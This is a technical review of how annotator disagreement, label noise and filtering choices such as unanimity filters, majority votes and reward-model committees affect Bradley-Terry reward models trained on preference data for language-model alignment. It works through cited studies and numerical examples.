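Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 0.85, the trained model chooses A 70% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. After the unanimity filter, it chooses A 93% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it chooses A 84% of the time without the filter and 99.4% with it. If the reward model treats A as certain to win, the gap is infinite and the trained model never produces B, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out.

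Tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three, so a developer can undo it by tripling $\beta$. Anyone who chooses $\beta$ by trying several values may do this without knowing that the filter changed the reward scale. Adjusting $\beta$ cannot replace the close pairs that the filter removed.

This repair fails if some pairs have more labels than others. A 70/30 pair with two labels gets a filtered gap of 1.69, while a 60/40 pair with five labels gets 2.03. The weaker preference now looks stronger, and no single value of $\beta$ corrects both.

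Unequal numbers of labels can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1.1, 1.0 and 0, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. Each comparison involving A has one label. Each comparison of B with C has two, and the developer drops it if the labels differ. In the remaining data, this doubles the gap between B and C from 1.0 to 2.0 but leaves the other gaps at 0.1 and 1.1. No set of rewards can fit all three gaps. With unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of 1.35, 1.43 and 0, so B ranks above A although most people prefer A in a direct comparison.

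### Why perfect annotators would reveal less

Annotators who always chose the better response would give a reward model less information than annotators who sometimes chose the worse one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for an agent that acts in a series of steps, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They asked which reward functions would still be possible after an annotator had compared every stretch of behaviour with every other an unlimited number of times.

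If the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise, the comparisons determine the reward for every step the agent could take. Without noise, they show only which stretches of behavior are better, so doubling all the rewards would leave every choice the same. In some environments, the same is true of any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

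Knowing the order of the rewards is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A model that produces the best and worst responses equally often averages 1.5, which is better than always producing the middle one. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same, but always producing the middle response is better.

Similarly, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) concludes that noiseless choices do not always identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour under the standard preference model, in which people compare the total reward in each stretch of behaviour.

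Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes become rarer as the reward gap between two responses grows, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. If annotators instead flip 25% of labels on every pair, every pair gets a 75/25 split no matter how much better one response is, and keeping all the labels gives each pair a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. The case for keeping conflicting labels is therefore much weaker when they come from carelessness than when the two responses are close in quality.

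### All labels or a majority vote

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out what a developer gains and loses by replacing an input's labels with their majority vote. In their model, each input's score is a weighted sum of its features, and a higher score makes a positive label more likely. They compare logistic regression on all $m$ labels per input with logistic regression on the majority votes.

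The same mathematics describes a simple reward model. If the inputs are the differences between two responses' features, the score is the reward gap and logistic regression is equivalent to Bradley-Terry training. Large neural networks are more flexible, so the results are only a guide to how they behave.

The direction of the weights determines which response gets the higher score, and their scale determines how confident the predictions are. The table shows what happens in the standard case as the number of labels per input grows. A model of annotators is "right" if it correctly describes how the probability of a label depends on the score.

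| | All labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, if the model of annotators is right | Correct | Too large, in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Variance of the direction, if the model is right | Falls as $1/m$ | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Variance of the direction, if the model is wrong | Levels off | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |

A model trained on majority votes learns more slowly because most of the labels become predictable. With many annotators, the majority is in doubt only for inputs very close to a 50/50 split, and only those inputs help locate the boundary. The disadvantage is small when nearly every input is close to 50/50, and grows as the inputs become easier.

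The lost scale is hard to recover from majority-vote labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that these labels fit any scale equally well unless the developer knows how many people voted and how the score affects their choices. A dataset that contains only majority labels should therefore at least include the number of votes behind each one.

Their experiments mostly support the theory. In one, 39 crowdworkers classified each of 108 photographs as one of two similar species of blue bird. Using all the labels gave significantly better accuracy and calibration than majority voting. In a set of 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each, the two methods performed almost equally, because more than 80% of the photographs had unanimous labels. Using all the labels worked better on the 441 photographs where at most 90% of annotators agreed.

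The theory behind the robustness of majority voting allows some annotators to be noisier than others, but it assumes that they all use the same direction. Preferences can violate this assumption. In the necklace example, some people want detail and others want brevity, so they don't share a direction that a majority vote could recover.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Keeping all the labels recovers the reward gap only if annotators notice what makes one response better. Suppose two answers about a medicine are equally fluent, but one contains a dangerous dosage error. Annotators who don't check the dose will split about evenly, and the reward model will learn to score the two answers about the same.

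Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a small change to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{reward gap}$$

The reward gap is the difference people would perceive if they considered everything relevant. The default covers habits such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. Attention can vary from pair to pair, and is low when the important difference is hard to see.

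A 70/30 split could come from a reward gap of 0.85 with an attention level of 1, or a gap of 8.5 with an attention level of 0.1. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate the terms. If defaults can vary freely, any set of rewards fits any set of frequencies. Even without defaults, any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair will fit, given suitable levels of attention. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind solves this.

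Xing's result is consistent with that of Skalse and colleagues, who assume that the noise level is known and the same for every comparison. Xing shows that the learned ranking can be wrong when the noise level varies. In one of his examples, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right about every pair. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B above A, because people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. In the earlier example, unequal numbers of labels caused the same reversal by exaggerating one gap.

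Low attention also makes labels less informative. For small gaps, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so cutting attention to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many labels. Giving annotators more time or a fact-checking tool may be a better use of money than collecting more quick votes.

Xing looked for signs of the problem in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, sampling noise would produce cycles that account for about 2.5% of the variation in log-odds. The actual figure was 4.2%, which such noise would reach less than 1% of the time. The excess is small, and it could also arise because the votes combine different prompts and people.

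Response times can help separate a close call from a difficult judgement. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Judging angles is far simpler than judging essays, so the link between response time and the size of the difference may be weaker in preference data, but recording response times is easy.

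Excluding conflicting pairs is a poor way to handle hidden differences. It prevents the reward model from learning that the two medical answers are equal, but it also removes a pair that an expert could have labelled correctly.

### Noisy preferences in simulated robots

Experiments with simulated robots show that even Bradley-Terry noise can do harm. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on preferences that a program generated from a known reward. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and measured the robots' performance by the known reward.

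The program departed from perfect choices in one of four ways: it followed the Bradley-Terry formula, gave too little weight to early events, flipped 10% of labels at random, or skipped pairs in which both behaviours were bad. The reward models generally still predicted held-out preferences well, but the robots performed much worse. With Bradley-Terry noise and with skipping, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect preferences.

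The reason is that a robot in training reaches situations that the preference data doesn't cover. In a feeding task, most of the examples showed a spoon approaching a patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Noise made such failures worse. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from noise-free preferences, but they were further from it in the situations the robots reached.

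These results show that a well-calibrated reward gap on the training pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They don't refute Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible behaviour. They also don't support excluding conflicting pairs, because Tien and colleagues compared noisy labels with perfect ones, which a developer can't obtain by deleting conflicts. The skipping condition was the closest to exclusion, but it removed bad pairs rather than disputed ones, and it also led to far worse performance.

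### What a reward model learns when people differ

If annotators want different things, a reward gap of 0.85 may mean that 70% of them prefer A, but it doesn't show how much either group cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this in *Distributional Preference Learning* as a case of *hidden context*, anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the labelling criterion or a passing mood.

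Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while high-income students would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model wrongly scores the answer without it higher, by ln 4, or 1.39.

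Keeping every label does not fix this, and excluding pairs with conflicting labels makes it worse. If the developer keeps only pairs whose three labels match, the share of labels that favour mentioning the grant falls from 20% to 1.5%.

The general result is that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats each of the others:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

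Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the reward model can assign any score to any response, and that every pair of responses is compared equally often.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count, an old voting rule, can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But all five annotators prefer B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, which puts B first under Borda count. A reward model trained on all the labels also ranks B first, while one trained on the majority vote for each pair ranks A first. Neither ranking is a mistake, since most annotators like A best and none of them ranks B last.

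Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite hidden context, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences vary in the same way for every response and are independent between responses. Random moods might roughly meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example does not, because income affects the value of one kind of response much more than others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

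They tested a real case with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half, but the input to a reward model trained on both halves doesn't indicate which criterion applied. They gave three reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. They counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher and measured its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

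| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Deleting the pairs whose labels conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data would remove the examples that show where the two criteria diverge. A developer who recorded which criterion each label was based on could instead train a reward model for each and decide explicitly how to combine them.

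For cases where nobody recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the response is good by some standards and bad by others, so conflicting labels help identify which responses to score cautiously. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of the range reduced to 13.4% the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful response scored higher, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

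Pairwise comparisons also reveal little about what groups of annotators exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises a proof that when annotators differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, but the same would happen if all six possible orders were equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because in the first case nobody puts B at the top. Projects that collect rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, lose this information if they store only separate pairs.

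## Why annotators disagree about which response is better

Researchers can separate slips from real differences in preference by varying one part of the task at a time. They can ask other people the same question to measure disagreement, or ask the same person again to measure inconsistency. They can also keep the person and the responses the same but change the instructions or the answer format, to measure how much the answer depends on how the task is presented.

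Disagreement and inconsistency are most informative together. BeaverTails annotators disagreed on 37.6% of helpfulness comparisons. Suppose each of them had also compared some pairs twice and contradicted themselves on 20% (an invented figure). Slips alone would then make two people disagree on 20% of pairs, even if everyone wanted the same thing. If two people's intended answers differ on a share $d$ of pairs, slips hide a fifth of those differences and create a false conflict on a fifth of the other pairs:

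$$0.8d + 0.2(1-d) = 0.376$$

This gives $d = 0.29$, and real differences would account for about 62% of the recorded conflicts. If people contradicted themselves on 30% of pairs, that share would be only 35%. Most widely used preference datasets can't show how often people contradict themselves because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out, the same person rarely judges the same response twice.

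### A measurement model for labels

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers use for unreliable answers. Annotator $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, with a tendency to give the correct label of

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ its difficulty, $\rho_i$ the annotator's lasting habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ temporary influences such as tiredness. A logistic function turns the total into a probability. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the annotator's own view of the item and the shared one.

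Asking the same person again changes only $\sigma_{ijt}$, whereas asking someone else also changes $\rho_i$ and $\delta_{ij}$. With only one answer per person, we therefore cannot tell whether two people hold different views or whether one of them would have answered differently on another occasion.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data, in which four experts judged their own and each other's explanations. They used two definitions of error: a departure from the consensus label, and a label that the annotator later rejected. For a typical item and annotator, the odds of departing from the consensus were 0.22, a probability of 18%. Item difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds, so the odds for an item one standard deviation harder than average are $0.22 \times e^{0.74} = 0.46$, a probability of 32%. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

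| | Departs from consensus | Later rejects own label |
|---|---|---|
| Typical item and annotator | 18% | 7% |
| Harder item | 32% | 8% |
| More error-prone annotator | 23% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 22% |

Errors depend mostly on the item under the first definition and almost entirely on the annotator under the second. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that they had a defensible reading in mind.

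Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth, but the evidence is thin. It comes from four people, and when they judged each other's labels, the largest source of variation was how strict each judge was (variance 1.16), followed by differences between items (0.94). The tendency of particular annotators to accept each other's reasoning is the better sign of distinct viewpoints, but it contributed only 0.23, and Chew and colleagues add that it could come from a shared shortcut or shared training.

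### Ten reasons for diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues, whose data includes the necklace pair, looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. That count includes pairs with high disagreement, which the developers had excluded from the public version of about 10,000 pairs and Zhang and colleagues restored.

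The researchers called a pair of responses *diverging* if annotators favoured opposite responses, unless everyone's preference was slight or absent. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then categorised another 50 diverging pairs from each to check their agreement, which was moderate. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages of pairs with each cause add up to about 160%.

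| Class | Category | What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
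| Refusals | Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining a task as impossible for the model | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors, hallucinations and degenerate outputs | Whether a response has a fault, and how serious it is | 14% | 24% |

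For example, one user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot described itself as a reliable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table can't fully support this, because it has no category for annotators' mistakes, and its "errors" row covers faults in the responses. If an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button, the two responses would still usually differ in length or format, and a researcher looking for a reason would attribute the disagreement to that difference. It would help to know how often the same differences occur in pairs on which all annotators agreed.

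The study does establish that people usually had something to disagree about. An expert could perhaps settle the pairs in the "errors" row, but checking can't settle how long advice about necklaces should be. The shares also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why it has many more disputes over refusals.

### How reward models score divided pairs

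Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either majority votes or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 other pairs. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave the preferred response an average win probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the one trained on all the labels. Training on majority votes made the model more confident, as the arithmetic of reward gaps predicts.

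But neither version could distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. The table shows how often each model ranked a random divided pair as more contentious than a random agreed one. Guessing would score 50%. For the Bradley-Terry models, a smaller reward gap counts as more contentious.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: finds divided pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: finds divided pairs |
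|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Probabilities of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

This limits the case for keeping every label. Ten votes on a pair determine the best reward gap for that pair, but a reward model has to predict the gap on pairs it has never seen. These models predicted gaps about as large for pairs that divided annotators as for pairs they agreed on. Perhaps divided pairs contain more conspicuous differences, such as a very long answer next to a very short one, and the models learned to react to those. The last two models in the table output a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number, and they were better at identifying divided pairs, with little or no loss of accuracy.

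Relabelling disputed pairs with a language model would also hide the disagreement. A model given a widely used judging prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged, about the same as in the pairs on which they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who used the judge to settle these disagreements would adopt its tendency to favour compliance.

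### The same responses in two formats

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether disagreement depends on the format of the task. Two graduate students, from a group of 33, labeled each of 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses side by side. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

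The difference between the two ratings implies a preference, which can be compared with the direct choice. In the table's remaining cases, one of the two was "no preference".

| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both using ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two people, both choosing directly | 59% | 19% |
| One person, ratings against direct choice | 60% | 12% |

The same person's ratings and direct choices matched barely more often than two people's judgments in the same format. Direct choices were also no more reliable than ratings, although developers often prefer them because they expect them to be.

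Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared which items were most disputed in each format. Only about a quarter overlapped, and they conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that the design of the task matters more. The same two people labelled each item in both formats, so a stable difference in taste between them should usually have appeared in both, and mostly it didn't. But ordinary inconsistency would also change which items were disputed, and the study can't separate this from the effect of format because nobody repeated a task in the same format.

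In that study, deleting the most disputed items raised chance-corrected agreement between annotators on direct choices from 0.43 to 0.72. That rise was nearly guaranteed, because the deleted items were the ones with the least agreement. The match between each person's ratings and their own choices is a better test of whether filtering made the labels more reproducible, and it rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

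The researchers also used small language models as annotators, counting the response to which a model assigned a higher probability as its preference. Agreement between models was mostly above 0.8, though many comparisons were between versions of the same model. Models and people shared fewer than 7% of their most disputed items. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and current ones may resemble people more, but disagreement between models is probably not a reliable way to predict where people will disagree.

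### Asking the same annotator again

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. It found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 cases, so in the others the person may just have liked one response more.

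The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no preference to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

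The researchers based these categories on their own judgement of the content. They counted inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that people contradict themselves but not how often.

The paper tested the effect of wording using three pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected. The prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Some people gave the two prompts ratings more than 30 points apart: 5% did so on a pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% on a pair about software security and 24% on a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Some of this may be a reasonable response to the wording, because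 the first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms while the second mentions maximising power, and the average rating was 15 points lower for the second.

### Removing annotators instead of items

The paper did not use repeated questions to find that removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

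$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings}}$$

The paper treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because ratings within a theme then vary as much as ratings picked at random.

But prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings, especially in a dataset built to span all levels of harm. Suppose Dana rates five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while Eli rates them 85, 85, 90, 90 and 95. If random sets of five ratings have an average variance of 800 for both people, the ratio of same-theme variance to that average is 1 for Dana and 0.02 for Eli. Yet Dana may be distinguishing carefully between the prompts and might give the same ratings next week, while Eli may be reacting to the topic.

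The measure could therefore make people look more consistent if they consider a whole theme harmful. This might partly explain why the half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper interprets the gap as evidence that inconsistent people are more permissive.

To see how this affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, excluding the less consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and excluding the more consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure probably combines both experiments, since adding the two counts gives 18.7%.

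That is still a lot, but the test made changes likely. It removed half of the annotators rather than a few outliers, which would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points. Li and colleagues had also aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of their 11 harm levels, where a small shift in rating can move a prompt across the threshold. Removing a random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison.

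Even so, the experiment illustrates a risk of excluding annotators that excluding disputed texts doesn't have. Excluding texts removes borderline cases, but everyone's standards are still represented in the rest. When annotators are excluded instead, the borderline cases stay in the data and are labeled by the standards of those who remain. If the people removed are more lenient than average, the resulting classifier will be stricter, although nobody chose a stricter policy.

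The paper's statistics also give little reason to blame individual annotators. Inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. In the paper's statistical model, differences between annotators account for about 11% of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between themes account for about 51%. Rewriting the instructions for the worst themes might therefore help a developer more than dismissing the worst annotators. According to the paper, whether filtering annotators improves a reward model is an open question.

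It recommends repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that each annotator sees 15 to 20 repeats. On a $5,000 job, 500 repeats would cost about $250. However, 20 repeats are too few to judge an individual annotator fairly. If a developer excluded everyone who matched their earlier answers less than 70% of the time, about 9% of annotators with a true rate of 80% would be excluded by chance. Pooled across annotators, the 500 repeats would estimate the overall rate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from slips.

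### Impossible labels and differences of judgement

Some labels are wrong whatever the annotator's taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model that gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. Some of its training pairs also have quality labels: "bad" for scores of 1–3, "normal" for 4–6 and "good" for 7–9. The method doesn't allow the chosen response to have a lower quality label than the rejected one, which leaves six of the nine possible combinations. If the chosen response is labelled "bad" and the rejected one "good", the method's formula gives the pair a probability of zero whatever the model's parameters are, so the model can't learn from it.

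Annotators who prefer the same response can still disagree about how good the responses are. One may think a good response beat a normal one, while another thinks a normal response beat a bad one. The paper argues that the model can represent this disagreement as a distribution with two peaks.

This rule only works on records with at least two parts that can contradict each other, and an ordinary preference pair contains only one choice. Both of the opposite verdicts on the necklace answers are logically consistent, and adding quality labels wouldn't change that. One annotator could call the long answer good and the short one normal, another could say the reverse, and both records would be among the six permitted combinations.

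If both records stay in the data, the learned distributions still may not show what the conflict was about. Suppose seven of ten people prefer A to B. The model fits these votes perfectly if B always scores 5 while A scores 9 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, which makes A look highly divisive. It fits them equally well if A always scores 5 and B's score varies widely, or if B stays at 5 and A scores 6 or 4, which makes A look barely divisive. So we can't tell from the votes which response divided people, or how strongly. The paper's quality labels might help, but for general data an AI system produced them, with simple manual correction, so they don't record how several people judged each response.

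Developers can detect more contradictions if they ask annotators linked questions. For example, a BeaverTails harmlessness ranking breaks the written guidelines if it puts an unsafe answer above a safe one. If a dataset identifies its annotators, developers can also look for people who reversed their choice on a repeated pair or whose choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

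One person can give contradictory answers without making a mistake. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, people's ratings and direct choices favoured opposite responses on 12% of pairs. Comparing responses side by side can reveal a flaw that is easy to miss when reading them separately, and a person may apply different standards to the two tasks. A strict filter that deletes these pairs would be justified only if ratings and direct choices measure the same preference, which the study gives some reason to doubt.

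## Removing doubtful preference pairs and what it does to the trained model

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a developer who wants to remove doubtful pairs has to predict which labels other people would dispute. Developers usually do this with reward models or language-model judges. These work much like the classification filters and have the same weakness, because a flagged label may be wrong or just hard to predict.

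### Flagging pairs by their reward gap

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, look for pairs whose labels a group of reward models contradicts. They published a revised version the same year as *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train ten reward models on the whole dataset, each with the pairs in a different order.
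2. For every pair and every model, subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.
3. Average the ten reward gaps.
4. Sort the pairs by this average and treat the lowest as suspect.

In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of useful advice, and the average gap was −5.86. In another pair, a user wanted help with a running routine, both responses asked what kind, and the gap was 0.003. In a third, the annotator preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over a response that claimed to provide it, and the gap was 9.16.

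The closest classification method is discarding examples with high loss. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair with gap $d$ is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, which falls as the gap grows, so for any one model the pairs with the lowest gaps have the highest loss. Averaging over ten models reduces the effect of training order. But each model scores pairs it has trained on, without the cross-validation that confident learning requires. With enough training, the models would fit the wrong labels too, as the image classifiers did on CIFAR-10N.

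### Committees and judges

Yeh, Wang and colleagues recommend using a committee of reward models instead (*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, 2024). Yeh and Li built one from six high-scoring public models (*Clean First, Align Later*, 2025). Each model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one. A majority rule flags the pair if at least four of the six models vote against the label, and a unanimity rule requires all six.

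These rules correspond to Brodley and Friedl's majority and consensus filters. If each model independently misjudged 20% of pairs, the majority rule would flag 90% of wrong labels and 1.7% of correct ones. The unanimity rule would flag only 26% of wrong labels and almost no correct ones. But three of the six models are built on the same language model, Gemma-2-27B, so they probably share some mistakes.

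Brodley and Friedl's classifiers were also trained on the dataset they were checking, whereas other people's preferences shaped the public models in the committee. The committee can therefore flag a label because the annotators wanted something different from those people.

A single language model can also detect doubtful pairs. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both responses from 1 to 10 and flagged the pair if the rejected response scored higher. This resembles relabelling by a stronger model, as in *Protect*. Which pairs get flagged depends on the judge's instructions, which here asked for helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail. A judge with these instructions would probably flag the label of anyone who preferred the short answer about necklaces.

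The choice among the three methods is unlikely to depend on money or computing time. For about 160,000 pairs, Yeh and Li estimate that the judge costs about $350. Training eight reward models and computing the gaps took less than 16 hours on four H200 graphics processors, and the committee took less than six hours.

### Estimated noise rates

About 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF's training set had a negative average gap. Wang and colleagues treat these labels as potentially incorrect, but a good reward model should contradict many labels even if nobody made a mistake. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher, and the 30% of labels that favour B get a negative gap.

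Anthropic's early agreement figure predicts almost exactly the observed share. Its researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. If every pair divides people in the same proportion, with a minority share of $q$, then

$$1 - 2q(1-q) = 0.63, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.245$$

About 24.5% of labels would then reflect a minority preference and get a negative gap. The match with the 25% figure may be partly coincidence, because splits vary between pairs and the reward models had trained on these labels. Even so, the 25% figure isn't evidence that a quarter of the labels are errors.

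In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise rates for five public datasets. They ran Cleanlab, the confident-learning software, on each dataset and divided the number of flagged samples by the total.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
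| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The large difference between the top three rows and the bottom two probably comes from the type of label. The top three datasets contain ratings of individual responses, which Pan and colleagues used: severity of harm for PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness for HelpSteer and an overall score for UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and SHP, which is based on votes for Reddit comments, contain only comparisons.

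HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so Pan and colleagues appear to have split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Many of the apparent errors may come from this splitting, as with Docta's results for Anthropic Harmless, which makes 38.97% a poor estimate of how often annotators chose the wrong response. The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF describes its severity ratings, not its preference labels.

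### Why one noise rate is not enough

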